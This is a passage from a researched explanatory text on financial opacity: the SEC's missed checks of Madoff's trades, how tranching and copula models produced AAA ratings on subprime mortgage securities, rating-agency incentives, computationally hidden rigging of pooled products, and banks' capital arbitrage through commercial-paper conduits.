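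√(0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.62.

A fund with a true standard deviation of 4% a month would report about 2.5%, and a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5 would look like 0.81. The fund would also seem to move half as much with the market as it really does, because half of each movement shows up later.

Evaluators can correct much of this distortion. In the example, the correlation between returns in neighboring months is 0.55, and an analyst can use such correlations to estimate the weights and recover the true volatility. The analyst can also recover the missing half of the fund's market exposure by comparing its returns with the market's in the current month and the previous two.

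Slow appraisals can cost investors money even when nobody intends to deceive them. Suppose the fund in the example holds $100 million before the 10% loss. A month later it reports $95 million, although its assets are worth $90 million. If clients who own a tenth of the fund withdraw at the reported value, they receive $9.5 million for assets worth $9 million, and the remaining clients lose the $500,000 difference. Anyone who suspects the valuation is out of date therefore has a reason to withdraw before the others.

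O'Reilly's *Detecting Abnormal Return Patterns* notes that analysts have read serial correlation both as a sign of fraud and as a result of holding assets that rarely trade. A fund's holdings help separate the two. A property fund should have smooth returns, and honest appraisals should delay gains about as much as losses. Madoff claimed to own government debt and shares in America's largest companies, both of which have daily market prices, so slow appraisals could not have explained his smooth returns.

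### The check that the SEC never completed

Suspicious returns are a reason to check whether the assets exist. The SEC had the power to check Madoff's, and it received repeated warnings. *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (2009), by the agency's Inspector General, counts six substantive complaints between 1992 and 2008, treating three versions of Markopolos's complaint as one. Two articles in 2001 also questioned Madoff's returns. The SEC conducted three examinations and two investigations related to his investment business but never verified his trading with an independent third party.

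The SEC came close to catching Madoff several times. In 1992, its staff wanted records from the Depository Trust Company (DTC), which keeps central records of who holds American securities, but they got the records from Madoff instead. In an examination that began after a hedge-fund manager's complaint in 2003, the staff drafted a request for trading data to the NASD, the brokers' own regulatory body, but never sent it because they thought the data would take too long to review. In 2005, another team asked a bank that Madoff had named about his trades. The bank reported no recent activity in his account, and nobody followed up.

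Both teams concentrated on whether Madoff was trading ahead of his customers, and so assumed that he was trading. The investigation that followed Markopolos's 2005 submission focused mostly on whether Madoff should register as an investment adviser and whether his clients got adequate disclosures. An SEC e-mail from that November described the submission as raising "some of the same issues we investigated". The investigators did ask the NASD whether Madoff held any options on a particular date, but when they were told he held none, they took no further steps.

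In May 2006 Madoff gave the investigators his DTC account number. He expected them to call DTC the following Monday and expose him, according to ABA Journal's *Madoff Thought Jig Was Up in 2006, But SEC Didn't Check Trades*.

For the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009), consultants compared DTC's records with the trade confirmations Madoff had sent to one client, Fairfield Sentry. According to the confirmations, Fairfield Sentry owned 35,682,300 shares in 14 large companies on January 26, 2005. Madoff's whole firm held 90,200 shares in those companies at DTC, probably for its brokerage business. A call to DTC could have revealed this discrepancy of almost 400 to 1, which would have been hard to ignore. The staff might also have needed to ask foreign institutions, because Madoff had told examiners that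 he traded in Europe.

Madoff's clients and their auditors could not have obtained the trading records that the consultants used, but they could compare the returns with the strategy and ask who was trading all those options with him. Kotz found that numerous private firms did this and decided against investing. Others were reassured that the SEC had examined Madoff and found no fraud, and Madoff himself mentioned the examinations when potential clients hesitated.

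## How did risky mortgages become top-rated securities?

Investors who bought American mortgage securities before 2008 relied on credit ratings, much as some of Madoff's clients had relied on the SEC's examinations. Three agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, issue most of these ratings, which grade debts by the risk that the borrower will not pay. The highest grade is AAA, the lowest investment grade is BBB−, and investors call anything below that junk. Fitch estimates that 0.19% of AAA corporate bonds default within ten years, compared with about 10% of bonds just below investment grade.

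Subprime mortgages are loans to people with weak credit histories, and hardly any of them would have earned a high rating alone. Yet banks pooled them into securities, and slices rated AAA, the highest grade, typically made up 80% to 95% of the total value. *The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009), which explains how this worked and why it went wrong, reports that about 60% of all structured products (securities built from pools of assets) worldwide were rated AAA, compared with fewer than 1% of corporate bond issues.

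### Two loans and two tranches

Banks divide the claims on a pool of loans into tranches, ranked by the order in which they bear losses. If every investor instead owned an equal share of the pool, each share would be as risky as the average loan.

Suppose a pool contains two loans. Each pays $1 with a probability of 90% and nothing with a probability of 10%. The bank sells a junior tranche, which bears the first $1 of losses, and a senior tranche, which bears the second. The junior tranche fails if either loan defaults, and the senior one only if both do. If defaults are independent, the probabilities are

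Junior: 1 − 0.9² = 19%

Senior: 0.1² = 1%.

Half of the pool is now much safer than the loans in it. With three loans and three tranches, two-thirds of the pool is safer than the loans, because the senior tranche fails 0.1% of the time and the middle one 2.8%.

The bank still has to sell the junior tranche. It can combine that tranche with the junior tranche of another, independent pool and divide the combination into a new senior and a new junior tranche. The new senior tranche fails only if both of the original junior tranches do, which has a probability of 0.19², or 3.6%. The bank has made another fairly safe security out of the riskiest parts of the first two pools.

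All of these figures depend on the defaults being independent. Suppose instead that one year in ten brings a housing slump. In a slump each loan defaults with a probability of 55%, and in other years with a probability of 5%, so the average is still 10%. The senior tranche now fails with a probability of

0.1 × 0.55² + 0.9 × 0.05² = 3.25%.

The same method gives the other figures in the middle column below. In the last column, either all the loans default or none do.

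| Probability of failure | Independent defaults | Shared housing slump | All default together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single loan | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Junior tranche | 19% | 16.75% | 10% |
| Senior tranche | 1% | 3.25% | 10% |
| Senior tranche after re-pooling | 3.6% | 7.2% | 10% |

The probabilities for the original junior and senior tranches add up to 20% in every column, because tranching moves losses between investors without removing any. When defaults are more likely to coincide, more of the losses reach the senior tranche.

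An analyst who doesn't know which column is right should assign odds to each rather than choose one. Giving equal odds to the first and last columns, for example, puts the senior tranche's probability of failure at 5.5%, more than five times the figure for independent defaults. Coval and colleagues recommend treating the inputs as uncertain in this way, and point out that far fewer securities would then qualify for AAA.

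### How small errors grow

A collateralized debt obligation, or CDO, is a pool of debts that a bank sells in tranches. The debts are often tranches of earlier pools. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crisis, CDOs created new demand for the lower-rated tranches of mortgage securities, which could be hard to sell. In Moody's data, the share of CDOs, by value, that were backed by other structured securities rose from 2.6% in 1998 to 55% in 2006.

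Coval and colleagues simulated this process with 40 pools of 100 bonds each. Every bond had a 5% chance of defaulting within five years, and investors recovered half their money after a default. The correlation between defaults in the same pool was 0.20. The junior tranche of each pool bore losses up to 6% of the pool's value, the mezzanine (middle) tranche bore losses from 6% to 12%, and the senior tranche bore the rest.

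On the agencies' scale, the bonds would have been rated just below investment grade. The mezzanine tranches earned BBB−, and the senior tranches, which made up 88% of the value, earned AAA. The researchers then pooled the 40 mezzanine tranches and divided that pool at the same levels. This time even the mezzanine tranche earned AAA.

Small changes in the inputs lowered that rating sharply. If the bonds' chance of default was 7.5% instead of 5%, the re-pooled mezzanine tranche fell from AAA to the BBB range. At 10%, it lost half of its expected payoff and fell below the lowest rating. At 12.5%, the re-pooled senior tranche fell to the B range, well into junk. Raising the correlation from 0.20 to 0.60 cut the re-pooled mezzanine tranche's expected payoff by a quarter and lowered its rating to C.

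The senior tranches of the original pools held up much better. Doubling the chance of default to 10% reduced their expected payoff by only about 0.01%, although their rating still fell to the A range.

The difference arises because the mezzanine tranches are narrow. Since investors recover half of each defaulted bond, a mezzanine tranche loses nothing until 12 of the 100 bonds default. By the time 24 default, it has lost everything, while an investor in the whole pool would have lost 12%. All 40 mezzanine tranches have these same limits, so a general rise in defaults can wipe out most of them at once.

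The simulation also made re-pooling look safer than it was, because it assumed that defaults in different pools were independent. Real mortgage pools contained loans from similar regions and years, and their borrowers all depended on house prices.

### The copula model and fifty years of rising prices

To rate a tranche, an agency has to estimate how often the loans in a pool will default together, whereas it can rate one company's bond without considering which other companies might fail at the same time. All three agencies' CDO software used versions of a copula model, a method of linking separate probabilities.

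The model gives each loan a random score that represents the borrower's fortunes. If a loan has a 10% chance of default, it defaults whenever its score is in the lowest 10% of possible scores. In the popular Gaussian version, the scores follow a joint normal distribution. A simple form is

Xᵢ = √ρ × M + √(1 − ρ) × Zᵢ,

where *Xᵢ* is the score of loan *i*, *M* is the state of the economy, which affects every loan, and *Zᵢ* is the borrower's own luck. *M* and *Zᵢ* are independent and follow standard normal distributions. The number ρ is the correlation between any two scores.

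Suppose each loan in a large pool has a 10% chance of default, and the economy does worse than in 99% of cases. If the correlation ρ is 0, 10% of the loans still default. If ρ is 0.1, at least 28% do, and if it is 0.3, at least about half do. The protection that a senior tranche needs therefore depends heavily on ρ, which nobody can observe directly.

In the Gaussian version, when one loan has an extremely bad score, the chance that another loan's score is at least as bad also shrinks as the first score gets more extreme, unless ρ is 1. In a housing slump, the link between loans can become stronger as losses grow, because lenders sell the homes of borrowers who have defaulted, which pushes down prices and leaves other borrowers owing more than their homes are worth.

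Analysts had little relevant history for estimating any of this. Subprime lending grew from $97 billion in 1996 to about $600 billion in 2006, and national house prices rose throughout those years. A borrower who could not keep up with the payments could usually sell the home or refinance the loan, and the data then showed no default.

In March 2007, the investment firm First Pacific Advisors asked Fitch about the main inputs to its model. Fitch's analysts named borrowers' credit scores and the assumption that house prices would keep rising by a low to mid single-digit percentage a year, as they had for 50 years. They said the model would start to break down if prices stayed flat for a long time, and would break down completely if prices fell by 1% or 2% for an extended period. In that second case, losses might reach AA or AAA tranches. National house prices later fell by more than a quarter.

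Some investors had noticed the problem earlier. Financial Advisor's *Concealed Danger* reports that Scott Simon, who ran mortgage investing at the fund manager Pimco, told a conference in 2005 that the agencies' models were badly wrong because refinancing and home sales were preventing so many defaults. He and other investors were demanding AAA tranches with more protection than the agencies required.

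### Losses that arrive in the worst years

Even a correct rating would have left out an important risk, because a rating describes how likely a security is to default, or how much it can be expected to lose, but not whether the loss will come during a recession. In the housing-slump example, 55% of a single loan's defaults happen in slumps. For the senior tranche, it is 93%, because the two loans rarely default together in a normal year.

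Coval and colleagues compare two securities that could have the same rating. One is a catastrophe bond, which fails after a hurricane or an earthquake. The other fails only if the stock market falls below a certain level. An investor can spread money over many catastrophe bonds whose failures are unrelated, but the stock-market securities all fail in the same crash. Investors should therefore demand a much higher return for holding them. A senior tranche of a large pool resembles the stock-market security, because individual borrowers' luck averages out and only a severe downturn can cause losses large enough to reach the tranche.

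The buyers of senior tranches were in effect selling crash insurance, much like Lo's imaginary fund. Coval and colleagues found that these buyers earned much less than they could have by taking the same risk through stock-market options. The yields looked attractive because investors compared them with those of other AAA debt. Banks had a further incentive to buy, because they needed less capital to hold top-rated securities.

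### What happened to the ratings

House prices began to fall in 2006, and mortgage defaults rose. The agencies started downgrading subprime securities in large numbers in July 2007. On one day in January 2008, S&P downgraded, or warned that it might downgrade, more than 8,000 mortgage securities and CDOs, according to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, a 2011 Senate subcommittee report.

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006. According to the Senate report, the agencies cut more than 90% of the AAA ratings on subprime securities from 2006 and 2007 to junk. CDOs made from mortgage securities did at least as badly. The investment bank Merrill Lynch underwrote 30 AAA tranches of such CDOs in 2007, and 27 of them had fallen to junk by the middle of 2008.

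By mid-2008, the prices of AAA subprime tranches from 2007 had also fallen to half their face value, according to Heitfield (2017). An index of BBB-rated subprime securities issued in early 2007 fell from 98 cents on the dollar to about 5 cents by August 2008, so the CDOs that had pooled such securities were almost certain to fail.

A downgrade to junk means losses have become much more likely, but many of the original AAA mortgage tranches still paid nearly everything they owed. The commission counted a security as impaired if it had lost principal or if Moody's had cut it to one of its two lowest grades. By the end of 2009, only about 4% of AAA subprime securities from 2005 to 2007 were impaired. The share was about 10% for securities backed by Alt-A mortgages, which typically went to borrowers with better credit but incomplete paperwork, and 71% for the AAA tranches of mortgage CDOs. In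 the simulation, too, the senior tranches of the first pools held up much better than those made from mezzanine tranches.

Ospina and Uhlig (2018), in *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008*, tracked payments on private mortgage securities through 2013. Securities first rated AAA had lost 2.3% on average by then, and the subprime ones among them had done better than the rest. Ospina and Uhlig concluded that the rating agencies had overrated AAA mortgage securities only modestly.

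A loss of 2.3% is still large for an AAA security, for which Senator Carl Levin, in a 2010 statement, gave a historical expected loss rate of less than 0.05%. An investor with no debts could hold the tranches for years and lose little, but one who had borrowed most of the purchase price could go bankrupt when the market value halved.

### Bad models or bad incentives?

The agencies have defended their ratings as honest mistakes. In *Testimony of Nicolas Weill* (2010), Moody's chief credit officer for structured finance said that in early 2007 the agency believed the mortgage securities it rated had enough protection. S&P said in HousingWire's *Credit ratings agencies a 'key cause' of the financial crisis* that its downgrades reflected an unprecedented deterioration in credit quality and did not cause it.

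This defense has some merit. The simulation shows that ordinary errors could ruin a re-pooled tranche, and the regulators and investors who relied on the ratings overlooked the same weakness. But the agencies knew about the danger. Both had published warnings about the mortgage market, including a September 2005 S&P report titled "Who Will Be Left Holding the Bag?" Moody's chief executive later testified that Moody's had issued such warnings since 2003. During this time, both agencies kept giving AAA ratings to thousands of new securities.

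Critics blame how the agencies were paid. The bank that creates a security usually pays for its rating. Levin compared this to one party in a court case paying the judge's salary. In 2006, structured products brought in 44% of Moody's revenue, more than corporate bonds did. When the SEC examined the agencies, it found a message from an analyst complaining that a deal "could be structured by cows" and her firm would still rate it.

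Companies had also paid for the ratings of their own bonds for decades, without a comparable failure. A committee of central bankers decided in 2005 that the conflict of interest was no worse for structured products than for corporate bonds, because agencies wanted to protect their reputations. But a bank can change the loans and tranches in a deal until the model gives the rating the bank wants, which is much harder for a company to do with its own business. Bonds that banks put into CDOs were later downgraded at least twice as severely as other bonds with the same initial rating. This is consistent with banks having picked bonds that were riskier than their ratings implied.

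Banks could also shop for ratings by asking several agencies and using the highest rating. *The Credit Rating Crisis*, Efraim Benmelech's summary of his research for NBER, gives an example from December 2005. After tightening its criteria, S&P put tranches from 18 deals on watch for a possible downgrade, and only S&P had rated 14 of those deals. The banks behind those 14 may have known that other agencies would be stricter.

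Shopping cannot explain most of the failures, however, because more than 80% of tranches had ratings from at least two agencies. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013) found that AAA tranches of CDOs rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one of them. The two agencies often disagreed about correlations and even about the quality of the loans, but the AAA tranches they approved were typically the same size. When one agency's assumptions were more lenient, the other tended to adjust its result upwards to match. Because of this practice, which the paper calls catering, investors who paid extra for a second opinion often did not get an independent one.

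The best evidence that the high ratings were not purely an honest mistake comes from one agency's adjustments to its own model's results. Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, compared the ratings of 916 CDOs with the output of a leading agency's main model. Their working paper reports that the AAA tranches were on average 12.1% larger than the model implied. The agency made the largest adjustments where the model allowed the smallest AAA tranches. CDOs with larger adjustments later suffered worse downgrades. If analysts had been adjusting for good reasons that the model left out, the adjustments should have made the ratings more accurate.

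The adjustments were too small to explain the whole collapse. An agency that strictly followed a model that left out falling house prices would also have given AAA ratings to CDOs that were bound to fail in a slump. Incentives probably had a larger effect by discouraging the agencies from fixing their models, since a stricter agency would have lost business to its rivals.

Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009), in *The alchemy of CDO credit ratings*, studied CDOs backed by corporate loans and found that the deals had very similar structures. Most of the deals' value was rated AAA, although the loans were typically well below investment grade. When banks build many deals to fit the same model, an error in that model affects every deal.

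But the corporate-loan deals came through the crisis well, and their AAA tranches lost almost nothing, even though they used the same techniques and their issuers paid the same agencies to rate them. The main differences were that corporate loans had a longer record that included recessions, came from many industries, and mostly had not been tranched before. This suggests that issuer-paid fees and tranching were most dangerous when combined with re-pooling and an untested assumption about house prices.

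### Settlements and reforms

In February 2015, S&P agreed to pay $1.375 billion to settle fraud claims by the Justice Department, 19 states and the District of Columbia. It acknowledged that business concerns had influenced decisions about its rating models but did not admit to breaking the law. Moody's reached a similar settlement in January 2017 for almost $864 million and acknowledged departing from its published standards without telling investors. No court ruled on whether either agency had committed fraud.

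The Dodd–Frank Act, the main American financial reform after the crisis, created an SEC office to inspect the rating agencies every year and required regulators to remove ratings from their rules. In 2014, the SEC barred sales and marketing staff from taking part in ratings. It also required agencies to report how their past ratings had performed and to review the work of analysts who left to join a client. Under another SEC rule, a bank that hires one agency to rate a structured product must make its data available to the other agencies so that they can publish their own ratings. The other agencies have seldom done so.

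Congress also tried to make agencies easier to sue over ratings in official offering documents. The agencies responded in July 2010 by refusing to let issuers quote their ratings. SEC rules required those ratings in the documents for many asset-backed securities, so new public deals could not go ahead. The SEC waived the requirement within days and later extended the waiver indefinitely.

Reformers had less success in changing who pays for ratings. In 2010 the Senate voted for a board that would assign rating agencies to structured products, so that banks could no longer choose them. The final law only required the SEC to study the idea, and the SEC never adopted it. The European Union now makes agencies rotate, but only for re-pooled securities, which have become rare. Issuers still choose and pay the agencies for most ratings. Some ratings that American insurers rely on are now private,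 so outsiders cannot compare them with later losses.

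## Can a financial product be too complex for its buyer to evaluate?

Investors relied on credit ratings partly because checking the securities directly was so much work. A buyer who tried might find that there was too much to read, that the answer depended on numbers nobody could estimate well, or that the calculation would take too long for any computer. More staff would help with the reading and better data with the estimates, but neither would help much with the calculation.

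### Too much to read

In *Rethinking the financial network*, Haldane (2009), then the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, estimated how many pages a diligent investor would have to read. By his figures, the prospectus for a typical mortgage security ran to 200 pages. A CDO contained about 150 such securities and had its own 300-page prospectus, so its buyer would have to read 30,300 pages (300 + 150 × 200). For a CDO-squared, which is built from tranches of 125 other CDOs, Haldane put the total at more than one billion pages.

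The last figure is a mistake. Haldane multiplied by the 300 pages of each CDO's prospectus when he should have added them. The same inputs give

300 + 125 × (300 + 150 × 200) = 3,787,800 pages.

At two minutes a page, that is still about 63 years of full-time work. The actual reading would have taken less time, because many of these deals held the same securities and much of the wording was standard. But the prospectuses describe only the pools, not the individual mortgages, and a single CDO could depend on as many as 750,000 mortgages.

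### Too much to model

Even an investor who had read everything would have needed to estimate how often the loans would default together, and the simulation by Coval and colleagues showed how much small errors in such estimates matter. Earlier research also found that sophisticated investment banks could easily differ by 17% in valuing the same complex product, and that one bank's valuations of different tranches of a single deal could contradict each other.

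### Too much to compute

Arora, Barak and colleagues (2012) argue in *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* that a buyer may be unable to tell a fair set of products from a rigged one, even if the buyer knows the correct model and can see which loans went into every product on the market.

The argument relies on problems that are much easier to create than to solve. Anyone can multiply 7,019 by 5,683 to get 39,888,977, but finding those two factors from the answer takes longer, and for numbers with a thousand digits no known method would finish in any plausible time. A seller could write a contract whose payoff depends on the factors of such a number. The seller would know roughly what the contract was worth, and the most sophisticated bank would have no idea. Nobody sells contracts like this, but the paper claims that ordinary-looking mortgage products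 can have the same property if four premises hold:

1. The seller knows which classes of loans are bad, while buyers know only roughly how many bad classes to expect. A class is a group of similar loans, such as those made in one state to borrowers with similar credit scores.
2. The seller divides the loans among many products and decides which loans go where.
3. Concentrating the bad loans in a few products costs buyers far more than spreading them evenly.
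4. No computer can find the concentration in a reasonable time.

The second premise matters because a seller with only one product has nowhere to concentrate the bad loans. The economist Peter DeMarzo showed in 2005 that pooling and tranching can protect buyers in that case. The seller keeps the junior tranche, which bears most of the uncertainty about loan quality, and buyers can infer from its size how confident the seller is.

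An example illustrates the third premise. Suppose a seller has 100,000 loans in 2,000 classes of 50. Sixty of the classes are bad, and all 3,000 of their loans default. Each of the other loans independently has an equal chance of paying $1 or defaulting. The seller creates 1,000 products, each containing 100 loans from different classes. A product pays $35 if at most 65 of its loans default. Otherwise it pays nothing, and the seller keeps whatever the loans brought in.

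A product with no bad loans has 50 defaults on average, with a standard deviation of 5, so the chance that it reaches the 66 defaults needed to fail is less than 1 in 1,000. If the seller distributes the bad loans at random, each product gets about three, which makes little difference. But if the seller puts 40 bad loans into each of 75 products, each of those products fails if 26 of its other 60 loans default, and the chance of that is 88%.

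| How the seller sells the loans | Products expected to fail | Buyers' expected loss from the bad loans |
|---|---|---|
| Directly, without any products | none | $1,500 |
| In products, bad loans spread at random | 2 or 3 | about $50 |
| In products, bad loans concentrated | about 67 | about $2,300 |

The last column shows the "lemon cost", the paper's measure of the damage. It is the difference between what buyers could expect if there were no bad classes and what they can expect when there are as many as they feared, placed wherever the seller likes. The name comes from George Akerlof's 1970 analysis of the used-car market, where sellers know which cars are defective and buyers don't. In the example, random pooling removes almost all of the lemon cost, while rigged pooling raises it above what it would be if buyers bought the loans directly.

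Re-pooling the products makes the difference larger. Suppose the seller also offers a CDO-squared that pays only if fewer than 35 of the 1,000 products fail. It would almost always pay without rigging and almost never with it.

### Why the rigging is hard to find

A buyer could draw a dot for every product and every class of loans, then draw a line between a product and a class whenever the product contains a loan from that class. Rigging would show up as a group of products and a group of classes with unusually many lines between them. Finding such a group is a version of the densest-subgraph problem in computer science. In a large market, an honest random distribution would almost never produce a group this dense, so a buyer with unlimited computing power could check every possibility and catch the seller. In the example, the buyer would have to check more than 10¹¹⁵ possible sets of 60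 bad classes.

In an example this small, a computer could quickly find the rigged products by comparing products in pairs, because two rigged products have almost 30 classes in common and two ordinary ones have about five. In the larger markets that the argument is about, a seller can make the pattern too faint for this or any other known method to detect, while it still changes the payoffs. This works because the number of defaults in a pool of *D* loans typically varies by only about √*D*/2, so on the order of √*D* bad loans are enough to make a product fail.

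Buyers may not be able to prove anything afterwards either. If bad loans always default, as in the example, the bad classes are obvious once every loan has paid or defaulted. But if the default rate is between 50% and 80% in bad classes and between 20% and 80% in good ones, half of the good classes look just like bad ones even then. For this case, Arora and colleagues show only that the rigged products can remain hard to locate, under a somewhat different model, so buyers might still be able to tell that something was wrong.

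### Does the argument apply to real products?

The result is considerably weaker for ordinary tranches, which lose value gradually once losses reach them, than for the products in the example, which pay everything or nothing. If each class contains 100 loans, the paper's formulas for ordinary tranches imply that random pooling reduces the lemon cost to about 1% of its level when buyers purchase the loans directly, and rigged pooling to about 10%, ignoring constant factors. Rigging then removes some of the benefit of pooling but still leaves buyers better off than with the plain loans. Arora and colleagues reply that real securities can behave more like the all-or-nothing kind, because even a small loss can lead to a downgrade and a collapse in the price.

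Nobody has proved that finding the rigged products is hard; it is an assumption. The 2011 version of *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* describes it as more specialized than P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems are much harder to solve than their solutions are to check. Computers often do well on problems that are hard only in the worst case, but the assumption here is that even typical, randomly generated cases are hard, as Healthy Algorithms' *Dense-Subset Break-the-Bank Challenge* points out. Cryptographers have proposed a code based on a similar assumption, which suggests that experts take it seriously. A better algorithm for finding rigged products would still reduce the amount of rigging a seller could hide.

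Sellers and regulators could also change the products. A trusted public authority could supply the random numbers that decide which loans go into which pool, although real sellers have to satisfy other constraints when they build a pool. A contract could fine the seller heavily if anyone found a suspicious concentration, but a seller might create one by accident, and a buyer who found it could use it to get out of a bad investment. Arora and colleagues say that a different payoff formula would solve the problem in their simple model. To manipulate the payoff, a seller would have to plant many more bad loans, and existing algorithms could find those. They left the construction of the formula to a later paper.

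Buyers who suspect rigging can refuse to buy or insist on a lower price. Sellers then bear the cost, including honest ones who cannot prove their honesty. In the paper's example, a seller needs cash and values a dollar's worth of loans at only 90 cents. Selling the loans directly costs the seller 6.2% of their full value, compared with what a fully trusted seller would get. Products that buyers can verify reduce this cost to 2.3%. If buyers have to assume the worst, it rises to 8.5%, barely better than the 9% cost of selling nothing. These figures depend on the example's assumed inputs, but they show that careful buyers would have avoided the products or paid much less for them.

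Some sellers could exploit what they knew without making a product computationally hard to evaluate. In 2010 the SEC alleged that Goldman Sachs had let Paulson, a hedge fund betting against mortgages, help choose particularly bad ones behind a CDO called Abacus. The buyers did not know this, and two banks lost almost $1 billion within months of the deal.

### Did complex deals do worse?

If buyers had treated complexity as a warning, complex deals should have offered higher yields. Furfine (2014), in *Complexity and Loan Performance*, examined about 40,000 commercial mortgages in 334 deals issued between 2001 and 2007. Over those years the median pool tripled in size and the median number of AAA tranches doubled. Loans in the more complex deals performed worse, but neither the securities' prices nor the sellers' retained share of the risk reflected this.

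An earlier presentation, *Deal complexity, loan performance, and the pricing of commercial mortgage backed securities* (Furfine, 2011), compared the number of tranches in a deal with the chance that each of its loans was still performing in early 2010. The estimates were adjusted for the loan's observable features, later changes in property prices, and the year, location and firms involved. When the total number of tranches stayed the same, each additional AAA tranche was associated with a 1.1 percentage point lower chance that a loan was performing. A larger total was associated with a slightly higher chance, by about 0.4 points per tranche, so an analyst who only counted tranches might have concluded that complex deals were safer. Adding one AAA tranche to an otherwise unchanged deal was therefore associated with a fall of about 0.7 points, when roughly 90% of the loans in an average deal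 were performing.

*Complexity in Structured Finance* (Ghent, Torous and Valkanov, 2019) also found that securities in more complex deals defaulted more often and earned less. An increase of one standard deviation in complexity was associated with 18% more defaults among AAA securities, but not with higher yields. A 2014 version of the paper, by Valkanov and Ghent, measured complexity from the deals' offering documents and also found that the rating agencies were more lenient with complex deals.

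### Hiding risk or meeting demand?

A bank may also add tranches because investors want different things. Furfine describes a $1.3 billion deal from February 2011 in which the banks split a five-year AAA class into three, with average lives of 2.4, 4.8 and 7.1 years. The split made the deal more complex without hiding anything. It let investors choose how long to lend, and their protection against losses stayed at 17.1%.

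Loans in complex deals did worse, and there would be little reason for that if complexity had only served to meet demand. The mortgage studies suggest that complexity helped to hide poor quality, or at least that buyers missed a useful warning. They cannot show why banks made the deals complex. A bank with weak loans may have wanted to disguise them, or it may have added tranches to attract enough buyers for loans it knew were hard to sell.

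Buyers did notice some signs of risk. Begley and Purnanandam (2013) found in *Design of Financial Securities* that home-mortgage deals with a larger equity tranche, the most junior slice, had fewer foreclosures. Investors paid more for securities from these deals than for others with the same rating. They could read the size of this tranche in the documents, which was much easier than judging the whole structure.

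The evidence that sellers passed on their worst loans is also mixed. Ghent and Valkanov (2012), in *Likely and Unlikely Reasons for Selection into Securitization*, found that commercial mortgages in securities were no more likely to default than those that lenders kept. Brown, in a law-review article, pointed out that there had been neither widespread defaults nor evidence of fraud in the $800 billion market for commercial mortgage securities. The computational argument is about how sellers distributed the bad loans among their products, which neither finding addresses.

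None of these studies tests that argument directly. Investors could have overpaid because they trusted the ratings, used poor estimates or didn't read the documents, and any of these would produce the same relation between complexity, defaults and yields. To detect rigging, researchers would need to know which loans a seller considered bad and where the seller put them, but there is no complete public record of these trades. Even with one, researchers might face the same hard computation as the buyers.

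## Why did banks keep the risk that securitization was supposed to spread?

If banks had used securitization only to pass bad loans to buyers who could not evaluate them, the buyers should have borne the losses. Regulators also expected the risk to leave the banks, though they saw this as a benefit. In 2004 Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, said that the largest banks had shed much of their credit risk to "institutions with far less leverage". But in the last quarter of 2007 Citigroup wrote down $18 billion, almost all of it on highly rated tranches it held (Erel, Nadauld and Stulz, 2012, *Why Did Holdings of Highly Rated Securitization Tranches Differ So Much*).

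### How much capital a bank needed

Before the crisis, American banks followed international rules known as Basel I, which set minimum capital at 8% of risk-weighted assets. Each type of asset had a weight meant to reflect its risk. Corporate loans had a weight of 100% and most home mortgages 50%. In 2001 American regulators gave top-rated tranches a weight of 20%.

A bank could also move mortgages into a separate vehicle that borrowed from outside investors, and give that vehicle a liquidity line, a promise to provide cash if the investors stopped lending. Until 2004, American regulators required no capital for a line that ran for a year or less. After that, they counted only a tenth of the line when calculating how much capital the bank needed.

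| How the bank holds $100 million | Calculation | Required capital |
|---|---|---|
| Mortgages, as loans | 50% × 8% | $4 million |
| Top-rated mortgage tranches | 20% × 8% | $1.6 million |
| Mortgages in a vehicle with a liquidity line | 10% × 50% × 8% | $0.4 million |

The lower capital requirement for tranches was partly justified because other investors bear the first losses, but the bank keeps the tail risk. Suppose a bank pools $100 million of mortgages, sells the junior $10 million and keeps the rest. Its required capital falls from $4 million to $1.44 million. The bank loses nothing if the mortgages lose 5% of their value, but if they lose 15% in a housing slump, it loses $5 million, more than three times the capital it had to hold.

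Capital rules encouraged banks to split the risk this way. Erel and colleagues note that a dollar of the most junior tranche could require more than fifty times as much capital as a dollar of a highly rated one.

Banks could save even more capital by moving mortgages into a vehicle, without selling any of the risk. With $4 million of capital, a bank could hold $100 million of mortgages itself or guarantee $1 billion of them in a vehicle, where a 1% loss would cost it $10 million. Economists call this regulatory arbitrage, which means rearranging a risk so that the rules require less capital, without reducing the risk itself.

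### Vehicles that borrowed for thirty days

Banks called these vehicles conduits. *Securitization without risk transfer* (Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez, 2013) traced them from 2001 to 2009. A typical conduit bought assets that would take three to five years to pay off. It raised the money by selling asset-backed commercial paper, which is debt secured on the assets and usually due within 30 days. When the paper fell due, the conduit sold new paper to repay the old. The amount of this paper outstanding in the United States doubled from $650 billion in January 2004 to $1.3 trillion in July 2007, more than the amount of US Treasury bills outstanding.

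The main buyers of the conduits' commercial paper were money market funds, which may hold only very safe debt, so nearly every conduit needed a guarantee from its bank. The strongest type, a credit guarantee, obliged the bank to repay the paper whatever happened to the assets. Regulators required as much capital for this guarantee as for assets on the bank's own books, and commercial banks seldom used it.

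Banks preferred liquidity guarantees, which required them to repay the commercial paper only if the assets behind it were not in default. Taken literally, these terms left investors with the losses on assets that failed. But most contracts defined default by a measure that changes slowly, such as the share of borrowers behind on their payments. If house prices dropped and investors refused to buy new paper, the old paper would almost always fall due before the assets met that definition. The bank then had to buy the assets at full price, even if they were worth much less.

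Two weaker types of guarantee left investors with more of the risk. Some conduits could postpone repayment, usually by up to 60 days, which gave the assets more time to default. Structured investment vehicles (SIVs) also issued longer-term debt that no bank had guaranteed.

Acharya and colleagues give several pieces of evidence that banks chose liquidity guarantees to save capital. The market stopped growing in 2001, when regulators considered raising the capital requirement after Enron collapsed, and picked up again after they decided in 2004 against a large increase. Spain and Portugal did not allow the capital saving, and their banks sponsored no conduits. Among large commercial banks, those with less equity relative to their assets issued more paper with liquidity guarantees, but not more with the other guarantees, which saved no capital.

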